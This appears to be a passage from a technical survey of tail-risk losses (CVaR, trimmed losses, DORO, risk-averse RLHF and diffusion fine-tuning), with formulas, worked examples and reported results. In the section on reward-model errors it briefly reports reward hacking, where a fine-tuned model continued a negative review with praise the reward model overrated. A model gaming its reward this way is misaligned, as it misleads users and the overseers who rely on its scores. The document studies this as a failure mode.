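The losses in the first three rows have a breakdown point of zero, because one bad value can move the prediction as far as we like, even in a huge dataset. Tail losses make it move faster. The last row is a trimmed loss, which ignores the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses.

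Robustness also depends on the loss used for each example. With absolute error instead of squared error, minimizing the average gives the median, which has a breakdown point of 1/2. Minimizing CVaR gives the midpoint between the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the targets. Its breakdown point is therefore α/2, which falls to zero as CVaR approaches the maximum loss. Absolute error no longer gives this protection once the model has inputs, because a single example with an extreme input can tilt the whole regression line.

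For linear regression, a trimmed loss that drops the share ε of examples with the highest losses has a breakdown point of ε or 1 − ε, whichever is smaller. If the share of bad examples exceeds ε, some of them stay in the average. If it reaches 1 − ε, the model can fit the bad examples perfectly and drop the good ones. *Statistical Robustness of Interval CVaR Based Regression Models under Perturbation and Contamination* (You and Liu, 2026) extends this result to several nonlinear models, including some neural networks, under conditions on the data and the loss.

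They also fitted a piecewise linear function to synthetic data while replacing up to 10% of the distribution with points from a much steeper function. Fits that minimized the average loss or the CVaR at α = 0.5 became unstable with any contamination. Fits that minimized a loss ignoring the worst 5% of examples were stable until the contamination passed 5%.

### Using a larger tail

The mildest remedy is to raise k in the average top-k loss, which is the same as raising α. If 100 bad examples have the highest losses, they get all the weight at k = 100 but only 10% of it at k = 1,000. Hu, Ying and colleagues (2022) note in *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* that this reduces the influence of outliers but does not remove it.

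Label noise also sets a lower limit on α. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, and that the network can't tell which. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf), where y is the label (1 or −1) and f is the network's score. If the network gives the true class a score of size s between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − s on the correct labels and 1 + s on the flipped ones. For α between 0.01 and 1, this gives

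$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{0.01\,(1+s)+(\alpha-0.01)(1-s)}{\alpha}.$$

The slope of the loss in s is (0.02 − α)/α, so the best score is 1 when α is above 0.02, and the network predicts the true class. When α is below 0.02, the best score is 0 and the network doesn't predict either class. This matches a theorem by Fan and colleagues, which guarantees the correct prediction under the hinge loss if α is more than twice the lowest achievable error rate. So with 1% label noise, a developer can't safely set α to 0.001 to focus on a case that makes up 0.1% of the data. The calculation doesn't apply to a network large enough to memorize individual examples, but such a network learns the wrong labels.

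### Dropping the worst examples first

A stronger remedy is to drop the m largest losses and average the next ones, down to rank k:

$$L_{m,k}=\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{(i)} .$$

For the ten losses used in earlier sections, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.9. The trimmed version with m = 1 and k = 3 drops the largest loss, 4.0, and averages the next two, 1.8 and 0.6, to give 1.2. It stays at 1.2 if the largest loss rises from 4.0 to 40.

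Three lines of work use this formula under different names. Hu and colleagues call it the average of ranked range and choose m and k directly. You and Liu analyze it as interval CVaR, with both ranks set as percentiles. DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) drops a share ε of the points and takes the CVaR of the rest, so m = εn and k = m + α(n − m). *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies the same two steps to models that predict the time until an event.

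The trimmed loss is harder to minimize than CVaR because it is not convex, even when the individual losses are. Hu and colleagues write it as the sum of the k largest losses minus the sum of the m largest. Both sums are convex if the individual losses are. Their algorithm replaces the second sum with a linear approximation, minimizes the resulting convex problem, and repeats. To set m, the developer needs to know the share of outliers or have a clean validation set.

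At each step, DORO sorts the losses in a mini-batch, drops the εn largest, and takes a gradient step on the CVaR of the rest. A dropped example can return in a later batch, but while it is excluded, its loss can fall only through what the network learns from other examples.

### DORO's experiments

Zhai and colleagues first tested how much outliers matter on COMPAS, the criminal records dataset. They trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. On the reduced data, both were accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the DRO methods performed much worse, while ERM was only slightly affected.

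The label flipping is better evidence than the removal of 1,000 examples from COMPAS. Networks reach only about 69% accuracy on COMPAS, so the removed examples probably include many correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

The main experiments compared ERM, CVaR and the CVaR version of DORO on COMPAS, the CelebA faces and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the network must classify as toxic or not. The table gives average accuracy on new examples, then accuracy on the worst group.

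| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 68.5% / 68.2% | 69.4% / 69.1% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 92.9% / 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 90.5% / 68.0% |

Trimming recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost on CelebA, and also raised accuracy on the worst group. It made training steadier too. In a separate CelebA test, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes over the data was 11.5 points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR with DORO and 0.7 for ERM.

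However, Zhai and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose α, ε and the best training checkpoint. When they instead chose the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy, DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as ERM's 45.8%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation CVaR gave 39.8%. *Contextures* (2025) explains that a lower CVaR doesn't always mean a lower loss on the worst group. So the gain on CelebA depended on information that a developer who uses CVaR to protect unknown groups wouldn't have.

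Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, doubt that CVaR is a good starting point, because it can amplify the effect of outliers. They protect against shifts that move data points a limited distance rather than reweight them, and they use a robust mean estimate to limit the influence of bad training examples. They prove that the error grows no faster than √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted training examples, but only for linear predictors with certain convex losses.

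### Subsampling and slack variables

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggested two remedies for the maximum loss's sensitivity to outliers. The first is to train on a random sample small enough to miss the outliers. Suppose a dataset of a million examples has one outlier and 4,605 examples of a rare case. A random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing the outlier and contains about 46 of the rare examples.

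Their theorem covers this ratio of about 4,600 rare examples per outlier. If 10,000 of the million labels were wrong, the sample would have to shrink to about one example to have the same chance of missing them all. Subsampling therefore works for a few stray errors but not for ordinary label noise.

The second remedy gives each example a slack variable ξᵢ, which is 1 if the training method treats the example as an outlier and 0 otherwise. With at most K outliers allowed, the objective is

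$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\max_i\;(1-\xi_i)\,\ell_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\in\{0,1\},\;\;\sum_i\xi_i\le K ,$$

where w stands for the network's weights. The best choice of ξ removes the K largest losses, so training minimizes the next largest one. For the ten losses and K = 1, that is 1.8.

Choosing whole examples to remove makes the problem hard to optimize. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler therefore also allow fractional slack, replacing each loss ℓᵢ with ℓᵢ − ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the problem convex if the losses are convex. But slack of at most 1 can't cancel an arbitrarily large loss, so this version gives less protection against outliers.

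### When errors outnumber the rare case

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 (1%) have wrong labels and another 100 (0.1%) are correctly labelled examples of a rare case. The network fits all the others well. We drop the 1,000 photographs with the highest losses and train on the next 100. The result depends on which of the two kinds has the higher losses:

| Higher losses | Rare photographs in the worst 100, without trimming | Rare photographs dropped | Rare photographs in the next 100, after trimming |
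|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| About equal | about 9 | about 91 | about 9 |
| Rare case | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Trimming works perfectly in the first row, makes no difference in the second and removes the whole rare case in the third. Even in the first row, the developer has to know the noise level precisely, because dropping 1.1% instead of 1% would remove every rare photograph.

Trimming is much safer if rare examples outnumber mislabelled ones. With 5,000 rare photographs and 500 wrong labels, dropping the 500 worst-fitted points leaves at least 4,500 rare photographs. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler assume throughout that outliers are fewer than rare examples, because otherwise training could not benefit from the rare ones.

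CelebA is close to this limit. Its smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training data, and DORO worked best with ε = 0.005. As ε increased, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the best ε is close to the true noise level. It could also be a compromise between dropping outliers and keeping enough blond men.

DORO's guarantee weakens in the same way. If σ is an upper bound on the root mean square loss on clean data, and ε is at least the true noise level, Zhai and colleagues prove that

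$$\text{worst-group loss}\;\le\;\max\left\{3\,L_{\text{DORO}},\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where α is the share of the smallest group. For α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 300σ. A group of that size can't have an average loss above about 32σ in any case, so the guarantee is empty.

### Telling errors from rare cases

The most direct solution is to check the labels of the data points with the highest losses. In the example with 1,000 wrong labels, a second annotator needs to check only the worst 1,100 photographs. If this annotator is right 99% of the time and makes independent mistakes, they will confirm about 99 of the 100 rare photographs and 10 of the 1,000 wrong labels. The rare case then makes up about 90% of the confirmed photographs, compared with 9% of the 1,100 before the check.

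Real rare cases may be harder for people to label too, so the developer may need several annotators or an expert. The checks also have to be independent of the original labelling, because rerunning the same automatic face detector, for example, would repeat its mistakes.

The network's predictions during training give a weaker clue that is easier to get. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a benign mole labelled as a melanoma with a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, couldn't reliably separate such cases. Throughout training, predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagreed with the label, while predictions for difficult but correctly labelled images sometimes agreed with it. A correctly labelled rare case that the network never learns would still look mislabelled.

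*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds that detectors of wrong labels work better after calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) changes the training loss so that examples whose labels are probably wrong no longer influence the network. This is the opposite of tail training, and if a low predicted probability is the only sign of a wrong label, it can also stop the network from learning from rare cases.

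Group labels also help, because Group DRO averages the loss within each group. If errors are spread evenly, a rare group of 100 photographs has about one wrong label, however many there are in the rest of the dataset, and the other 99 photographs dominate the group's average loss. If the errors are concentrated in the rare group, however, Group DRO gives them extra weight, so the developer has to correct the labels before training.

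## Tail losses in fine-tuning language models and other generative models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer who wants to use a tail loss must first decide what counts as a data point. This choice determines which failures the loss protects against. A data point can be a prompt (the text the model responds to), one sampled answer, a pair of answers that a person has compared, or a whole source of training text.

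Suppose a model writes ten answers to each of two prompts, and each answer gets a harm score, with higher scores for more harmful answers. All ten answers to the first prompt score 6. For the second prompt, nine answers score 0 and one scores 5.

| Tail | Contents | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of all 20 answers | Two answers to the first prompt | 6 |
| Worse half of the prompts, by average cost | The first prompt | 6 |
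| Worst 10% of the answers to each prompt | One answer to each prompt | 5.5 |

Only the last tail gives weight to the occasional bad answer to the second prompt. A tail over groups of users protects the group with the highest average loss, but it can also miss a rare bad answer in another group.

### Training on the worst answers in a batch

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fine-tune language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Fine-tuning then maximizes

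$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for moving far from the reference model, which is the model before this stage. Since high rewards are good, the tail here is the share α of answers with the lowest rewards.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train on this tail. Each iteration of their method, RA-RLHF, has four parts:

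1. Draw B prompts and generate one answer to each.
2. Score the answers with the reward model.
3. Keep the B₀ answers with the lowest scores.
4. Update the language model on these answers only.

B₀ starts at B, so that the model also learns from good answers, and then shrinks steadily to αB. In the paper's tests of different settings, B₀ reached αB only in the last 5% of training, so at α = 0.4 training used on average about 70% of each batch.

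They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, to complete film reviews positively and to continue texts from two collections, Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Before RLHF | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
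| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on reviews is uncertain, because the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF. The toxicity gains are smaller but clearer, with standard deviations below 0.08. All these scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't measure how bad the worst answers were. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the score on negative review prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

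Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF also beat RLHF over the full set of prompts, probably because the difficult prompts left the most room for improvement. But the fine-tuned GPT-2 became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

### A separate tail for each prompt

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail over the answers to each prompt and maximize

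$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big],$$

where G(x, Y) is the reward for answer Y to prompt x, minus a penalty for that answer. The penalty is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference model give to the answer. Each prompt has its own VaR, so a second network learns to predict the threshold t for each prompt. Training generates several answers per prompt and maximizes the average of t − max(t − G, 0)/α, which is the threshold formula turned upside down for rewards.

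The language model also takes α as an input. During training, α varies between 0.1 and 0.9, so a user can later choose its value without retraining. The extra input adds about 1% to the number of weights.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The table compares the adjustable model with RA-RLHF models trained at a fixed α. Each cell gives the average score of the worst 20% of answers and of the worst 80%, the latter being close to the overall average.

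| Training | Harmful requests | Film reviews | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

On the harm and toxicity tasks, RA-RLHF scored better in both columns at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.9. On film reviews, training at α = 0.9 raised the near-average score but left the worst 20% of reviews below the level of the original model, although the review scores varied a lot between runs.

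Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α. They also warn that a user could raise α to make the model less cautious, and they recommend restricting the range of α for medical and legal uses.

### Limiting the tail of harm

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It maximizes average helpfulness while keeping the average harm cost below a limit, so very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace this limit with a comparison of quantiles:

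$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a model's answers do not exceed, and κ is the required improvement over the reference model. In the CVaR version, the weight w is 1/α for the worst share α of costs and zero for the rest. The tail is taken from the answers to all prompts pooled together.

This constraint counts decreases in cost but ignores increases. If costs fall by 20 in one half of the tail and rise by 20 in the other, the integral is 10 even though the CVaR is unchanged. The constraint guarantees a CVaR reduction of κ only if costs do not rise anywhere in the tail.

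Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on the BeaverTails safety dataset. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower tail cost but a higher average cost, and its answers received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. The cost model classified 97% of its answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF.

### When the reward model is wrong

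The answers with the lowest scores may be ones that the reward model scored wrongly. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful. The reward model gives very low scores to 90 of them and, by mistake, to 2% of the harmless answers, or 198. The tail then contains 288 answers, 69% of which are harmless. The other ten harmful answers have good scores, so they are not in the tail.

This resembles mislabelled data, but a generative model can also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates (reward hacking). In an example from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF continuation, but it contradicts the rest of the review.

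An evaluation with the same reward model can't reveal such problems, so Liu and colleagues also used another language model as a judge. The judge preferred the adjustable model to the original in almost every comparison on the harm and toxicity tasks. But the other fine-tuned models in this test were also trained on tails, so the test doesn't show whether tail training beats average training.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared the CVaR version with Safe RLHF using an independent judge and HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The judge rated the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of cases, more harmful in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. The win and loss rates varied by about seven points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The advantage was smaller than in the first evaluation, but the prompts also differed, so the change of judge may not be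 the only reason.

Some tasks in mathematics and coding don't need a learned reward model because a program can check the answers. *RiskPO* (2025) applies risk measures to the rewards from these checks.

### Groups of users and uncertain preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on preference pairs. If a person preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, let R⁺ be the probability that the model gives to y⁺, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, and let R⁻ be the same ratio for y⁻. The loss is

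$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{R^+}{R^-}\right).$$

The function σ turns the number in the brackets into a probability, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice.

Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 80%. The loss is then 0.22 for the larger group and 1.61 for the smaller one. Minimizing the higher of the two group losses instead gives A a probability of 50%. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, and the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

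Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the highest group loss. Their algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses, as Group DRO does. They also add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently instead of compromising between them.

One experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was each country's most common one, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The baseline was IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, without group weights. Over five runs, IPO with group weights had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-fitted country, and a smaller gap between countries.

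Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective can reduce average performance and has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. It also protects only the named groups. For example, training on each country's most common answer does not help people who disagree with their country's majority.

Other methods protect against changes in the preference data without named groups, and differ in what the adversary may change:

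- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets it change the distribution of prompts by moving up to a share ρ of the probability. With the ten losses from earlier sections and ρ = 0.1, an adversary limited to reweighting would move a weight of 0.1 from the best-fitted example to the worst, which raises the average from 0.80 to 1.19.
- *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the prompt, both answers and the preference label change together.
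- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restricts the adversary to the preferences. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to settle what people prefer.
- *TPO* (2026) combines user groups, flipped labels and small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt.

Protecting against flipped labels makes the model less confident. If the adversary may treat a label as wrong with up to 10% probability, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer 90% probability, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%.

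### Weighting sources of pretraining data

A min-max objective can also decide how much text from each source goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. *DoReMi* (2023) does this in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model.
2. Train a second model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group and using its excess loss over the reference model.
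3. Use the resulting source weights to mix the data for a much larger model, and train that model in the usual way.

The excess loss prevents text that is just hard to predict from getting all the weight. Suppose the second model has losses of 4.0 and 2.5 on two sources, and the reference model has losses of 3.9 and 1.8. The second source then has the larger excess, 0.7 against 0.1. The larger model minimizes an average loss, so the min-max objective affects it only through the mix of sources, and rare documents within a source get no more weight than other documents in that source.

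### Changing the weights or only the sampling

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, lower the risk of bad images by changing the model's weights. They first use images from the original model to find a threshold t, then fine-tune the model once with the reward −max(t − r, 0)/α, which penalizes only images whose score r is below t.

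They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, with α = 0.2 and a reward model trained on human preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same computing time.

| Model | Average reward | Worst 20% | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| CVaR fine-tuning | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

CVaR fine-tuning improved the tail without lowering the average, but the images became less varied. Ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved more than 90% of the tail improvement.

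CVaR can also help a generative model reproduce rare, extreme data. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) fine-tuned seven models of daily river flow in the Ohio River basin. Errors fell by a typical factor of 9.5 overall and 5.4 in the tail.

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, leave the weights of the image generator alone and change how it samples. At each denoising step, their method works as follows:

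1. Generate several candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image.
2. Estimate the final cost of each candidate with a separate network, giving extra weight to costs above a threshold.
3. Pick one candidate at random, favouring those with low estimates.

Liang and Yu show that the search for the threshold t is not convex in general, correcting Wang and colleagues' claim that it always has a single optimum. For example, if 30% of images are equally bad and α = 0.2, one local optimum can allow them and another exclude them. A strong enough quadratic penalty on the threshold removes this difficulty.

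Their image tests also used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "cat". One reward favoured images that compress well, and the other was a learned aesthetic score. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average of the worst 20%.

| Sampling method | Compressibility | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −95.99 / −123.38 | 5.885 / 5.460 |
| Guided by average cost | −73.03 / −89.67 | 5.917 / 5.515 |
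| Guided by CVaR | −67.14 / −78.41 | 5.929 / 5.534 |

CVaR guidance improved both the average and the tail, although a CVaR objective doesn't guarantee a better average. The gain was substantial for compressibility and very small for the aesthetic score.

Sampling-time control lets a developer change the reward or α without fine-tuning the image generator again, though the cost estimator may need retraining. But it has to generate and evaluate several candidates at every step of each image. It also chooses only among the original model's candidates, so it has little effect if they are all bad. Anyone who runs the model without this sampler gets the original tail risk, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

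## Dependence on rare cases being in the dataset

A tail loss can raise the weight of an example only if the dataset contains it. At α = 0.01, CVaR can give an example 100 times the weight it has in the average loss, but a missing example still has zero weight. The tilted and chi-square losses have the same limitation.

### The chance that a rare case is missing

Suppose that a case has a probability of p and that the n examples in the training set are independent. The probability that none of them shows the case is

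$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

For a case with a probability of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Examples in the dataset | Expected number showing the case | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A dataset needs about 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of containing a case that occurs with probability p. By the same calculation, if a developer searches 100,000 examples for a case and finds none, its probability could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the case would appear about 30 times a day in a system that processes a million inputs a day.

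Held-out data can also lack the rare case. A test set of 10,000 examples would miss it 90% of the time, so the CVaR on the test set would usually look fine too.

Real datasets often cover less than these figures suggest, because their examples are not independent. A thousand video frames from one snowy drive are closer to one example of snow than to a thousand. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes CVaR training on sequences in which the dependence between examples fades exponentially with their distance in the sequence. Ignoring constant factors, n such examples are equivalent to n/log n independent ones, so a million would be equivalent to about 72,000.

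### How many examples carry the signal

Even when the dataset contains a rare case, a single example may not be enough. At α = 0.01, a case with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can supply at most 0.1% of the weight in the true CVaR. To make the case dominate, a developer has to reduce α to about 0.00001, and the tail of a dataset of 100,000 examples then holds just one.

In general, about αn examples determine the CVaR of a dataset. The fewer there are, the more the CVaR on the training set can differ from the CVaR on new data. Lee, Park and Shin, in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference for every network in a given class is at most

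$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(2R_n+\frac{M\left(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\right)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

M is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The Rademacher average, Rₙ, measures how flexible the class is. To compute it, we give each example a random plus or minus sign and find the network whose losses match the signs best. A class that can match random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training set.

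Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.05 and the dataset has a million examples. Even if Rₙ were zero, the bound would be 0.004 for the average loss, 0.039 for CVaR at α = 0.1 and 0.39 at α = 0.01. With 100,000 examples, the bound at α = 0.01 would be 1.24, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove a bound that is better for small tails and much better when the training CVaR is low. It applies to networks drawn at random from a distribution that training produces. For losses between 0 and 1, the average CVaR of these networks on new data exceeds the training CVaR, Ĉ, by at most

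$$\sqrt{\frac{5.4\,\hat C K}{\alpha n}}+\frac{5.4\,K}{\alpha n}+2r_n\hat C .$$

K is mainly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of networks after training and the distribution the developer chose before seeing the data. The correction rₙ shrinks as 1/√(αn), so the sample size appears only as αn, the expected number of tail examples. The table gives the bound for a million examples, K = 100 and 95% confidence.

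| Tail fraction | Tail examples | Bound if the training CVaR is 0.5 | Bound if it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| α = 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.078 |

K = 100 is optimistic for a large network. At K = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the second term alone is 5.4, so the bound is useless however low the training CVaR is.

Mansouri shows why no training method can avoid the dependence on αn. If we add zero-loss examples to any ordinary learning problem with non-negative losses until the original examples make up a share α of the total, the CVaR of the new problem equals the average loss of the original one. Minimizing CVaR with n examples is therefore at least as hard as ordinary training with αn examples.

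Privacy makes the shortage worse. In the simplest case, estimating the CVaR of a loss between 0 and 1 under differential privacy, Mansouri proves that the best achievable error is, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}\,\alpha n},$$

where a smaller ε_priv means stricter privacy. With 100,000 records and ε_priv = 0.1, the privacy term is 0.0001 for the average loss, compared with 0.003 for the statistical term. At α = 0.001 only 100 records are in the tail, and both terms are 0.1. At α = 0.0001 the privacy term reaches 1, so the estimate is worthless. The records in the tail often belong to unusual people, whose data a private method has to hide and a tail loss has to learn from.

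### Heavy-tailed losses

These bounds assume that losses have a known ceiling. In areas such as finance and flood forecasting, losses can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large values are rare but not negligible. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, require only that the losses have a finite variance and that their distribution is neither too steep nor too flat near the VaR. They use half the data to estimate the VaR. In the other half, they set losses below this estimate to zero and take a robust average, such as the median of several group averages. Their error bound falls as 1/√n and has one term for the error in averaging the tail and another for the error in estimating the VaR.

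Mulumudi and colleagues allow even the variance to be infinite. If the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite, with λ between 0 and 1, the error of CVaR training is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\;n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class. No method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. At λ = 1, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples. At λ = 0.5, it takes 1,000 times as many. The factor 1/α is back because the whole variation of the losses may now be in the tail, whereas a ceiling on the losses limits how much a tail of size α can contribute.

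Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that one observation can change which model has the lowest CVaR, even if the true CVaRs are far apart. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, α is 0.01, and models A and B have CVaRs of 5 and 8. If we replace one of A's ten tail losses with a loss of 100, A's CVaR rises above 14 and B looks better, although A's average loss rises by only about 0.1. The loss of 100 could come from an error in the data or from a real event that happened to be in the sample, and ten tail examples provide little evidence about which it is.

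### Measured gaps

Worst-case bounds on the generalization gap can be far larger than the gaps that occur in practice. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, compared bounds with measured gaps for a linear classifier with eight parameters, trained on flight data. They measured the gap as the difference in CVaR between training and validation data, at α = 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, with between 512 and 32,768 training examples. The bounds grew as the tail shrank, but the measured gaps did not consistently grow. In a second test, with a large image classifier at α = 0.8, their estimate of the bound was also far above the measured gap.

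This is only weak evidence that small tails are safe. The flight classifier was too simple to memorize its training data and was trained to minimize an ordinary loss rather than CVaR. Futami and Fujisawa also averaged the signed gaps over many samples before taking the absolute value, so large differences in opposite directions would partly cancel. A developer has only one dataset and depends on whichever tail examples it contains.

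### When a few rare examples are enough

A network can learn a rare case from far fewer examples than the general bounds suggest if it has already learned most of what it needs from the common cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove this for classifiers trained on typical examples mixed with a small share λ of rare ones, where the goal is an error rate of at most ε on each kind.

The obvious approach is to collect enough rare examples to learn the rare case separately. This requires a dataset of roughly VC(H)/(λε) examples, where H is the set of available classifiers. The VC dimension, VC(H), is the largest number of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way, so it measures how much data is needed to choose between them.

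The theorem improves on this by first using the typical examples to rule out most classifiers. Let H₁ be the classifiers with an error rate of at most ε on typical examples. Suppose that each classifier in H₁ has an error rate on the rare examples that is either at most ε or above some larger number c. Then it is enough to have

$$n\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\left(\frac{\text{VC}(H)\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\text{VC}(H_1)\log\frac1c+\log\frac1\delta}{c\,\lambda}\right).$$

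With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier in H that makes no training errors then has an error rate of at most ε on both kinds of examples. The first term is the usual sample size for learning the typical examples. The second is the sample size for the rare ones, which is lower than before because VC(H₁) can be much smaller than VC(H) and the rare examples only have to rule out classifiers with an error rate above c.

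In the face-detection illustration, the classifier learns to recognize eyes, noses, mouths and skin color from the typical photographs. It must still learn which of these four features a face must have, so H₁ contains 16 rules, one for each combination. The correct rule requires all four. Each rare non-face lacks one feature, and each feature is missing from at least an eighth of them. A rule that doesn't check for a nose is therefore wrong on at least an eighth of the rare examples, so c = 1/8.

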